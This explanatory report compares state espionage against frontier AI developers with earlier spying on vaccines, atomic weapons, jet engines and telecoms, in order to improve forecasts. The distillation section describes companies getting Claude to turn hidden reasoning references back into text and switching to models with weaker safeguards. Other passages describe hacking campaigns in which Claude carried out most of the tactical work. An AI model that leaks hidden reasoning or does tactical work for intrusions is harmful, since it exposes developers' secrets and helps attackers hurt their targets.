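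It could also redirect those attempts. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it makes distillation harder and checks its customers more carefully, because these measures close off easier ways to obtain a model's abilities. By the same reasoning, stronger protection for the weights should make employees, contractors and suppliers more attractive targets. Forecasters who rely on the vaccine record, which consists mostly of remote hacking, may therefore expect the wrong kind of attack.

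Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that people using false identities had already applied for jobs there and that it expected more of them. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join, a risk that limits on outgoing data cannot remove.

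## Reported attempts against AI developers

The public cases involving AI developers are all less clear than the one against Xu Zewei, whom a Chinese intelligence officer allegedly told to copy particular virologists' mailboxes. As of early December 2026, prosecutors do not seem to have charged anyone with breaking into a frontier AI developer on a state's orders. They have charged an engineer with stealing for a Chinese start-up, and American agencies have accused Chinese companies of copying models on a huge scale. It is debatable whether either amounts to targeting by a state.

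### Theft, copying and misuse

News about foreign hackers and American AI models can describe three different activities. A spy may steal from a developer, such as by copying its files or recruiting one of its engineers. A rival may copy a model by distillation through its public service, without breaking in. Or a hacker may use a model to attack someone else. Only the first resembles what states allegedly did to vaccine makers.

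The best-known incident of 2025 involved the misuse of an AI model. Anthropic announced in November that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* reports that Anthropic had high confidence in this attribution and said Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The campaign shows that Chinese state hackers find American models useful, but Anthropic supplied the tool and was not the target. AI was also the tool rather than the target in the recent breaches of CIA and FBI systems, in which China-linked hackers reportedly used an AI tool called Artex (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*).

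A forecaster who counted these incidents as attacks on AI developers would make the vaccine analogy look much better than it is.

### Early cases at OpenAI and Google

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' conversations. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but didn't tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024.

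Verdict's *Hacker stole OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023* says that the executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may well be right, but the company did not tell the FBI (Fortune, 2024), so investigators with access to intelligence about foreign hackers apparently had no chance to check. The breach prompted Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, to warn the board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from foreign governments. The incident is weak evidence that states target AI developers, but stronger evidence that such attacks can succeed, since someone did obtain what sound like algorithmic secrets.

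A phishing campaign in May 2024 has a stronger but still loose link to a state. The security company Proofpoint calls the group behind it SweetSpecter. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* describes its targets as American organisations working on AI in universities, private industry and government. Fewer than ten people seem to have received the May emails, and all were connected to one leading AI organisation.

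OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes emails sent to the company's staff by a group posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. Attached was a file called "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the document inside would have seen a list of ChatGPT error messages while a program that could take screenshots, run commands and copy data installed itself in the background. OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside source and found that its existing controls had kept the emails out of staff's company inboxes. The group had also written to personal accounts, which an employer usually can't filter.

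OpenAI called SweetSpecter a "suspected China-based adversary", which is weaker than saying that the Chinese government sent it. Proofpoint relied partly on traces of the Chinese language in the group's tools, had no further intelligence to support the attribution, and could not tie the campaign to a particular state objective with high confidence. China's government routinely denies such accusations, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (2024). SweetSpecter also used OpenAI's own product, researching software flaws and debugging code through its ChatGPT accounts.

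SweetSpecter's campaign is the closest match to the vaccine cases. As with the fake login pages sent to Gilead's executives in 2020, the attackers tried to deceive a few carefully chosen people. According to OpenAI, public reports had until then linked SweetSpecter mainly to political targets in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. The group appears to have added an AI company to its existing targets, much as Li Xiaoyu had allegedly added vaccine companies to his.

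The third early case involved an insider, Linwei Ding. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described the chips, the networking equipment and the software that Google uses to join thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. While at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that planned to train such models. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

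In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the secrets for the benefit of China. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions. Chhabria found that the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stand, and Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison.

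Prosecutors failed to prove that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. This was a fairly low standard, because Chhabria had ruled earlier, according to Courthouse News, that the law on economic espionage does not require a government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. The case is strong evidence that an insider can take valuable AI secrets, but it does little to show that a state asked for them.

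It also shows how a list of incidents can be wrong. One compiled from press releases in February would have included a proven case of espionage for China. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, still cited the espionage conviction in December without mentioning the acquittal. No court has tested the alleged state links in the vaccine cases either, but prosecutors say they have instructions from an intelligence officer in Xu's case, which they lacked in Ding's.

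### Copying through the front door

The largest body of evidence concerns distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had conducted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. OpenAI and Google disclosed similar campaigns the same month.

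In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

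Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so Chinese distillers go through resellers known as "transfer stations", which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. The distillers spread their questions over many accounts and several providers, so that no single company sees the whole pattern. When Anthropic closed one pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic soon moved to another.

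Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts for five companies. The last column shows these counts divided by the length of the period, with May to July taken as three full months.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
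| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

Anthropic also accuses MiniMax and SenseTime, for a total of seven companies, five of which are also on the agencies' list. This overlap is limited corroboration, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and may have supplied some of the agencies' information.

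Most of what a distiller collects is hardly secret, because any paying customer can see a model's answers. But Anthropic hides the full text of the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. Customers instead receive a coded reference, which Anthropic's system can use to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic says Moonshot saved these references, started new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into the original text. That is much closer to theft than asking ordinary questions is, but Just Security calls it a novel legal question whether extracted outputs count as trade secrets at all.

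The advisory says only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that the government ordered them to. The agencies don't publish the evidence for this assessment. Some of the advisory's details are also imprecise. Its list of models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025.

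Anthropic's findings suggest that the state did not closely direct the operation. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude so that they could return Claude's answers as their own and keep them for training. One of those customers, probably someone affiliated with the Chinese armed forces, had uploaded surveillance footage that included views from cameras outside military facilities. Others were engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau. A security service in charge of the operation would be very unlikely to let this material go to an American company. More likely, the companies were cutting corners for commercial reasons, and the government either tolerated it or didn't know the details.

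The distillation campaigns may not count as targeting under the strict definition, which requires a state to be behind the attempt. They still matter for a forecast because, if Chinese companies can get much of a model's ability by paying for it, their government has less reason to spend money and good hacking tools on stealing the weights. Sources disagree on how much ability they get. The agencies say that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, whereas Just Security considers the gain from any one campaign hard to measure from outside.

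Distillation also has limits that theft does not. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's researchers then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker. A state that wanted capabilities only Mythos had would have needed another way to get them.

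### Approaches to employees

Several cases made public in the autumn of 2026 involve people more than networks. On 18 November, American prosecutors announced charges against Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, for spying on the staff of a Silicon Valley company. The indictment doesn't name the company, but Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, reports that its description fits Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armed forces. D'iu allegedly photographed employees' laptop screens at cafés near the office and followed one woman for nearly 30 miles. Durns (2026), in *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley*, adds that the FBI found a notebook with ten employees' home addresses and an assessment of their strengths and weaknesses. D'iu's handlers also allegedly told him to leave his laptop at certain spots near the company so they could control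 it remotely and collect information from people nearby.

An FBI official said that the Russian government had "recruited, directed, and funded" D'iu. This is the most direct allegation of state control among the cases here, although no court has tested it. But Palantir doesn't train frontier models, and *DOJ accuses Russian national of spying on and harassing Palantir employees* (Moon, 2026) reports that the alleged motive was Ukraine's use of the company's software in the war. The case shows that Russia may be willing to send someone to Palo Alto to spy on engineers, but it is weak evidence about whether Russia wants the secrets of OpenAI or Anthropic.

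The case at OpenAI concerns a frontier developer, but prosecutors have not alleged that a state was involved. They accuse a former engineer, a Saudi national, of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. He pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations. IANS reports that investigators found hundreds of audio files on his computer and are still looking into what he meant to do with them. His lawyer says prosecutors have acknowledged finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia.

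The Nvidia case is less directly relevant, since Nvidia makes the chips that frontier AI developers use. In November three House committee chairmen described a woman linked to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset. Huang has told Congress that he doesn't believe she was a spy, and China's foreign ministry called the allegation unsubstantiated. It is unclear what, if anything, she is alleged to have sought.

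In a more relevant case from the New York Times investigation, an engineer in Google's AI division said a woman had approached him at a gym in New York, claimed to come from a town near where he grew up and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account, but neither said which country she might have worked for. A member of the security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy feigns romantic interest, had nearly doubled in a year.

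Anthropic has also warned investors about job applicants with false identities, although it accuses no state in the passage of the filing that Constantin quotes. Some applicants like this want secrets, but not all do. North Korean remote workers, for example, are known for taking jobs under false names, often simply to earn money for their government. Without knowing who applied and for which jobs, nobody can tell how many were spies.

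### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Apart from China, the states accused of vaccine hacking barely appear in the record of theft from frontier AI developers. The New York Times lists Russia and Persian Gulf states among the countries whose spies threaten American AI companies. There is no detailed public case of Russia, Iran or North Korea trying to steal a frontier developer's weights or methods.

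The Russian group APT29, which British, Canadian and American agencies accused of targeting vaccine research in 2020, is also known as Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that an operator whom public reports link to Midnight Blizzard had been using Claude to run much of its hacking, from writing malware to sending phishing emails. The operator had more than twenty targets, among them Ukrainian ministries, embassies, think tanks and drone makers. Anthropic doesn't mention any AI developer among the targets.

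The Russian operator stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. That choice fits a country at war better than one racing to build the best general-purpose model. However, Anthropic could see only what the operator did with Claude, so the report would not include any attempt the operator made against an AI company using other tools.

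Public reports about Iran and AI developers all describe misuse of the developers' models. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described Iranian and Russian operations that had used ChatGPT to plant propaganda in foreign media through invented journalists and think tanks. OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale. Two years earlier, it had blocked a hacking group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard from using its models, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese hackers target OpenAI employees in phishing attack*. By contrast, Reuters linked Iran in 2020 to a direct attempt on Gilead.

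Of the states in these reports, North Korea comes closest to having stolen from the AI industry. *AI Software Infrastructure Cyberattacks*, a short notice from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, describes a wave of attacks on software that the industry depends on. The attackers stole private information potentially worth billions of dollars and planted back doors on developers' computers. Google's threat intelligence group attributed one of the largest attacks to hackers linked to North Korea.

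That attribution is credible, but it covers only one attack in the wave, and the notice doesn't specify what those hackers wanted. Back doors on programmers' computers are as useful for stealing cryptocurrency, which North Korea does on a large scale, as for stealing AI secrets. The attack resembles the 2020 phishing of vaccine transport companies, in which hackers also went through suppliers. It may have been an indirect way of targeting AI developers, but the evidence doesn't justify counting it as an attempt to steal model weights.

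The vaccine record would have led a forecaster to expect attempts by more countries than have been reported. The three countries missing from the AI reports may be content with an open-weight or rented model, or they may have tried without getting caught.

### How the five predictions have done

The prediction that states would target AI developers at all looks right, but the evidence is thinner than its wide acceptance suggests. The phishing of OpenAI's staff in 2024 is the best documented attempt, but nobody has publicly shown that a government ordered it. The vaccine record, by contrast, includes Xu's alleged instructions and a joint assessment by three governments that Russian intelligence was responsible. At a House hearing in July 2026, the former homeland security official Frank Cilluffo said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies",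 according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). He was inferring this from what spies must want, as the vaccine analogy does, so his remark isn't independent support for the analogy.

Predictions from the vaccine record about which states would target AI developers were right about China and so far wrong, or at least premature, about the others. The record also offered little basis for expecting companies to be so prominent. Most vaccine accusations concern intelligence services and their contractors, whereas the most thoroughly documented offenders in AI are Alibaba, DeepSeek and their competitors. BrightGene, which copied remdesivir in early 2020, is a partial precedent, but nobody has shown that it stole anything.

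The vaccine record was least useful for predicting methods, since it contains nothing like distillation. The nearest equivalent would be the work of the Stanford scientists who recovered only the vaccine's sequence from used vials. A forecaster extrapolating from vaccines in 2021 would have given AI companies sound advice to watch for phishing and unpatched software, but would have missed the resellers and probably the woman at the gym.

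The distillation campaigns have lasted nearly two years and seem to be growing. The three companies that Anthropic accused in February accounted for 16 million exchanges, and by the summer Alibaba alone had passed 150 million, though part of the rise may be due to better detection. Public accusations of vaccine hacking seem to have declined within about a year, but there is no sign of a similar decline for distillation.

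The attempts had mixed success, which the vaccine cases could not have predicted. SweetSpecter apparently failed. The 2023 intruder succeeded through an internal forum and Ding through his employee account, while the distillers got enough from a public service to continue. None of them is known to have obtained the weights of a frontier model. This fits the view that thieves avoid the best-protected asset, but three or four cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

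### Little targeting or little disclosure

A small number of public reports is compatible with very different amounts of spying. If states made 100 serious attempts a year on frontier developers and one in a hundred became public, the public would hear of one case a year. The same would be true if states made five serious attempts a year and one in five became public. Estimating the number of attempts from public reports therefore requires evidence about what share of them becomes public.

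Some of that evidence suggests that companies leave many attempts undisclosed. OpenAI did not disclose the 2023 intrusion, and outsiders learned of it more than a year later, when two insiders told a newspaper. The approach to the Google engineer came out the same way. If suspected honey traps at Google really did nearly double in a year, there were presumably several, but the public has a detailed account of only one.

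Developers also have more reason to announce some kinds of incident than others. A company looks vigilant when it catches a distiller or bans a hacker's account, but would look careless if it admitted that a spy had copied its research. OpenAI has also asked the government to share intelligence to help against distillation, which gives it another reason to report such cases. The public record is therefore bound to overstate how common distillation and misuse are relative to theft. This may explain some of the contrast with vaccines, since vaccine companies had no equivalent of either to report.

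The small number of frontier developers may matter even more. In 2020, British and American agencies had to warn hundreds of companies, universities and hospitals, so a public advisory was practical. If an agency learns today that hackers are after American model weights, it can call the five or so developers directly. Distillation is an exception. Agencies issued public warnings about it, and stopping it requires cooperation from cloud platforms and resellers as well as developers. Forecasters who rely on the vaccine record will therefore expect too much public evidence from the same amount of hacking.

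Defence contractors with American security clearances must report suspicious contacts to the government. In its 2026 report, the agency that oversees them counted more than 22,000 such reports and identified roughly 2,900 incidents in which foreigners sought sensitive information or technology, according to IANS. Those figures may include AI developers, but only where they hold clearances, and nobody publishes a similar count for the rest of their work. The figures suggest that much ordinary probing never makes the news, though it would be a mistake to scale them to AI companies.

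Investigators are another bottleneck. According to the New York Times, a joint strike force of the Justice and Commerce Departments had charged 25 cases of technology theft by the end of 2024, and the Trump administration later disbanded it. Defense One reported in July that the White House had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one for quantum research. The Justice Department announced a new task force on advanced AI in November, though it also covers criminals who misuse models. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports complaints from some technology executives that the help they get from government investigators is one-sided. Companies that expect little in return have less reason to report attempts against them.

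All this makes it likely that states have targeted frontier developers more often than the public cases show, but it doesn't support the stronger belief, common in the industry, that states regularly steal model weights. Poor disclosure can explain why evidence of such thefts is missing, but it doesn't show that they happened. States may also have less reason to steal weights than that belief assumes, because weights go out of date quickly and rivals can get much of their value by distillation.

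The public record of attacks may improve for at least one company. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and American securities rules require listed companies to disclose cyberattacks that they judge material to investors. The theft of a frontier model's weights would presumably be material. But a company can't disclose a theft it never notices, and the US attorney general can delay a disclosure on national security grounds.

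## Espionage against technologies of lasting value

Vaccine research attracted spies for about a year, but atomic weapons, jet engines and telecommunications equipment have attracted them for much longer. These technologies kept their value for years, and only a few organisations knew how to make the first bombs or the best engines. If spies choose targets that have lasting value and that few organisations hold, these cases should be a better guide to AI than vaccines are.

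### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, a single American programme with British and Canadian partners, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress, lists three people who had definitely passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Allan Nunn May, and an army machinist, David Greenglass. The committee's staff added the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo, who had fled east in 1950, because they assumed that the Soviet Union now knew everything he knew. Between them, the four men knew about all three main American sites, which enriched uranium, produced plutonium and designed the weapons.

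All of them were insiders, and most of the project's spies acted out of sympathy for communism. Recruiting spies was difficult. According to the historian John Earl Haynes, on the website of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Soviet intelligence spent several years failing to contact anyone on Moscow's initial list. For a couple of years, its best information about the project came from Britain. Fuchs reached Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, as a member of a British delegation, and the Americans accepted Britain's assurance that he could be trusted and did not check for themselves.

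The spying continued after the war. Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 and kept passing secrets until about 1949. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014) describes how Theodore Hall moved from Los Alamos to the University of Chicago and supplied information about the hydrogen bomb from there.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that the four men had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The United States had built three plants to enrich uranium, each using a different process, before one process proved far better than the others. Fuchs had worked on that process, so the Soviet Union could save time by avoiding many of the false starts. An AI developer's records of failed experiments could similarly save a rival money.

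The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the historian David Holloway estimated that it would have taken another two or three years without spies. Forecasts from the time are a poor check on his figure, because the time saved would be about two years by one forecast and more than twenty by another. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that one estimate pointed to about 1951, while the physicist Arthur Compton said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

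### Jet engines

Only a handful of companies can make engines for large airliners. American prosecutors say that China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), whose Shanghai bureau allegedly directed Xu Zewei's vaccine hacking, spent years trying to get their technology. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal* describes a campaign by the ministry's Jiangsu bureau from at least January 2010 to May 2015, aimed mainly at an engine that a French and an American company were developing together. A Chinese state-owned company was then working on a comparable engine. According to Dark Reading, the hackers got into 13 companies, including several that made parts for the French-American engine.

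The hackers had help inside the French company's office in Suzhou. In January 2014 an employee, Tian Xi, allegedly infected a company computer with malware from an MSS officer. Security Affairs, which identifies the company as Safran, reports that he used a USB drive. When foreign police alerted the company a month later, its head of IT and security in Suzhou, Gu Gen, allegedly warned the hackers, who tried to cover their tracks the same day.

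A jury tested part of this account in November 2021, when it convicted Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer, of conspiring and attempting to steal aviation secrets. A judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, Xu had recruited the insiders in Suzhou. He also invited and paid aviation employees to lecture at Chinese universities. While some of these guests were at dinner with the MSS, he and his colleagues hacked or copied the computers they had left in their hotel rooms.

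In March 2017 an employee of GE Aviation, an American engine maker, received one of these invitations. Xu Yanjun wanted to know about a fan module that no other company had managed to duplicate. After the employee's trip, the FBI took over the employee's correspondence with Xu and, with GE's help, sent Xu a two-page document to keep him interested. Xu was arrested in April 2018 in Belgium, where he expected to meet the employee.

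According to the technology journalist Ross Kelly, the security company CrowdStrike believes that the hacking helped China develop the C919 airliner and may have saved billions of dollars across the whole aircraft. CrowdStrike also thinks that China is still a long way from having an independent industry. The C919 entered service with Western engines, so eight years of attempts to steal engine technology don't seem to have given China an engine it was ready to use, perhaps because documents leave out much of the process know-how.

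### Telecommunications and the Huawei verdict

On 24 November 2026 a jury in New York convicted Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, of conspiring to steal trade secrets. The jury found the company guilty on 10 of 12 counts, several of which concerned bank fraud and sanctions (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). Huawei plans to appeal.

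Huawei's alleged thefts went on for longer than those in either of the other cases. Butash (2020), in *What's in the New Huawei Indictment?*, notes that the trade-secrets charge covered 2000 to 2020. More companies also held the relevant technology. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Conglomerate Huawei and Subsidiaries Charged in Racketeering Conspiracy* mentions six American technology companies as victims, and other firms around the world made similar equipment.

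Huawei's alleged methods depended on ordinary business contacts. Prosecutors said it signed confidentiality agreements and then broke them, hired rivals' employees and told them to bring secrets, and used professors as go-betweens. It allegedly paid bonuses to staff who obtained confidential information. One worker removed a robotic arm from a competitor's laboratory so that colleagues could photograph and measure it. Prosecutors claimed these methods drastically cut Huawei's research costs and delays, but they gave no figure in their announcement.

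Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, argued that much of the material was already public and that prosecutors had presented isolated wrongdoing by a few of more than 200,000 employees as a grand conspiracy. The jury partly agreed, acquitting Huawei of racketeering, the charge that treated the company as a criminal enterprise. After the verdict, the US attorney, Joseph Nocella, still described a "decades-long pattern" of crime, according to *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets* (Davis, 2026). A guilty verdict on a conspiracy charge doesn't show which of the alleged thefts the jurors believed, so the case is better evidence that Huawei stole than that it did so continuously for twenty years.

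### Years of effort and people on the inside

| Technology | Period | Main methods | Holders | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | At least 1944 to 1949 | Insiders | One project in three countries | 18 months to 3 years |
| Jet engines | 2010 to 2018 | Hacking, insiders, invitations to staff | A few engine makers and their suppliers | Perhaps billions of dollars on one airliner |
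| Telecommunications | 2000 to 2020, as charged | Business partners, hired employees | At least six companies | Unknown |
| COVID-19 vaccines | January 2020 to spring 2021 | Mostly remote hacking | Over 200 projects | Unknown |

Spies in these older cases kept returning to the same organisations. At least four of the Manhattan Project's spies worked at Los Alamos. Xu Yanjun approached a GE employee in 2017, after years of attempts to steal engine technology from Safran. GE had probably helped to develop that technology, since it is Safran's usual partner in airliner engines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage* reports that an engineer from a different GE business was also convicted of conspiring to steal secrets to benefit China.

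Repeat targeting happens partly because there are few targets. If only one organisation holds a secret, every new attempt has to target that organisation again. A state that wanted the best American AI models would likewise have only three to five companies to target. A second source in the same place can also help confirm what the first provided. The Soviet Union received the design of the plutonium bomb from two spies, which made it less likely that the Americans had planted a false one.

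The role of insiders is harder to interpret. Nobody could hack Los Alamos in 1945, so the atomic case is no evidence of whether a modern state would choose insiders over hackers. The jet engine case is more informative because the MSS had hackers and still recruited employees. It used them together, with an insider carrying malware past defences that the hackers would otherwise have had to break.

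Insiders may play so little part in the vaccine record because recruiting them takes too long. Xu Yanjun asked the supposed GE employee for design information about ten months after the first invitation. Moderna took about as long to get from the start of production to its first efficacy result. The pandemic had also made it much harder to invite anyone to lecture in China. A spy who had started recruiting in January 2020 might have had nothing to show until the result was public, so hacking was the only method fast enough.

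An AI model could be out of date by the time a state had recruited an employee to steal it, but that employee could also copy the next model and explain the methods behind both. States would therefore have a reason to spend years cultivating people at AI developers, even if no single model were worth the wait. Forecasters relying on the vaccine record would have too little reason to expect such long-term recruitment, although Linwei Ding's thefts from Google have already shown how much an insider can take.

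### How far these cases can be trusted

The three cases are a poor sample because they were chosen for their fame, and the Manhattan Project's spies are famous because they succeeded. Few people remember Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project who was in contact with a Soviet military intelligence officer. The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (2023) recounts that the government found him out, removed him from classified work and never put him on trial. A forecaster who knows about Fuchs and Hall but not about Hiskey or the American scientists who ignored Soviet approaches will overestimate how often such operations work.

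Criminal cases have the opposite bias, because they involve only people who were caught. The best evidence about Xu Yanjun's methods comes from an operation in which he was unknowingly writing to the FBI. If other officers successfully recruited engineers in the same years, they may have used different and better methods.

Ladish and Heim cite a wider range of breaches, including a takeover of celebrities' Twitter accounts in 2020 and a theft from Nvidia that they thought teenagers might have carried out. These are reminders that a company can lose secrets to people far less capable than the MSS. But they chose their examples to illustrate security failures, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from them.

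A long list of cases is better evidence than three famous ones, though it doesn't solve the problem. The American think tank CSIS has compiled Chinese espionage cases since 2000, including the hacking of defence contractors and the theft of General Motors trade secrets for a Chinese carmaker. The list shows that the jet engine campaign was not unusual, but it leaves out undetected thefts and companies with valuable secrets that spies never targeted.

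Espionage can go undetected for decades. The 1951 congressional study identified three spies with confidence. Theodore Hall's role became public when the United States declassified decoded Soviet messages in 1995, and in 2007 Vladimir Putin gave a posthumous medal to George Koval, who had spied at the uranium plant. The Moscow Times (2019) reported on another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, whose role had been hidden for 70 years. By then, the number of known spies had at least doubled since 1951, even though this is one of the most closely studied espionage cases in history.

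### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Of the three, the atomic bomb is the one people most often compare to AI, and that comparison has drawn the most serious objections. One is that the spies may have mattered less than the story suggests. The historian Michael Gordin considers it an open question whether they saved the Soviet Union any time, since its scientists laboriously checked everything they received. He concedes that the stolen material greatly reduced their uncertainty. Kirkus Reviews, summarising Holloway's history, calls the Soviet hydrogen bomb largely a home-grown achievement.

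Checking a design usually takes less effort than inventing one, so Gordin's doubts probably go too far. But they do weaken the claim that a rival can catch up at once by stealing from a leader. The Soviet Union had world-class physicists and was willing to build an enormous industry. A state without the equivalent in AI, engineers and data centres, would gain less from theft.

The motives of the 1940s may not recur either. Soviet communism had admirers among educated people in many countries, and no government today has a comparable following among AI researchers. Patriotism, money or threats to relatives could motivate spies instead. So could a belief that nobody should keep powerful software secret, which is similar to Hall's view that an American monopoly on the bomb was dangerous. Commercial theft also carries lighter penalties. The United States executed two members of the Soviet network,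 Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whereas Ding's sentence was less than a year.

The most important objection for forecasting is that a bomb design doesn't go out of date the way an AI model does. A government that copied the 1945 design would have had a devastating weapon indefinitely, and jet engines stay in service for decades. AI developers also sell access to their products, so outsiders can study how a model behaves, which they could not do with an atomic bomb. The nuclear comparison therefore overstates the value of a single theft of model weights and leaves out distillation. It fits algorithmic secrets better, because a good method can outlast several models.

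The Huawei case is a poor guide to what an intelligence service would do, because the charges concerned a company acting for its own profit. It is more useful for predicting what Alibaba or DeepSeek might do, since their alleged distillation campaigns resemble Huawei's alleged abuse of confidentiality agreements more than anything the MSS is accused of doing to vaccine researchers.

### Using several reference classes together

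AI developers resemble all of these cases in some respects, so choosing one as the right precedent would raise the reference class problem again. A forecaster can instead answer the same question using each reference class and see how much the answers differ.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that some state will target AI developers in the next year at 97 per cent from the vaccine record and 99 per cent from the older cases. (All the estimates and weights in this example are invented.) The combined estimate is about 98 per cent however the forecaster weights the two. For the chance that a campaign beginning this year will still be going in five years, the forecaster might estimate 20 per cent from the vaccine record and 90 per cent from the older cases. Giving the vaccine record 70 per cent of the weight then produces a combined estimate of 41 per cent, while giving it 30 per cent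 produces 69 per cent.

A forecaster who used only vaccines would have said 20 per cent without seeing how heavily that answer depended on the choice of precedent. Vaccine secrets and jet engine secrets stay useful for different lengths of time, so the forecaster should find out which AI secrets a state is after. The vaccine record should count for more if the state wants model weights that will be outdated by summer, and the jet engine campaign if it wants training methods or a recruited employee who can supply one model after another.

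Agreement between the classes is weaker evidence than it appears, because they overlap. The MSS is behind both the jet engine campaign and some of the alleged vaccine hacking, and American prosecutors are the main source for both. If both cases show China using contract hackers, that is closer to one observation of one ministry than to two independent findings. The atomic case involves a different state in a different century, so a pattern that also appears there, such as entering through a less careful partner, is less likely to reflect only the habits of the MSS or of American prosecutors.
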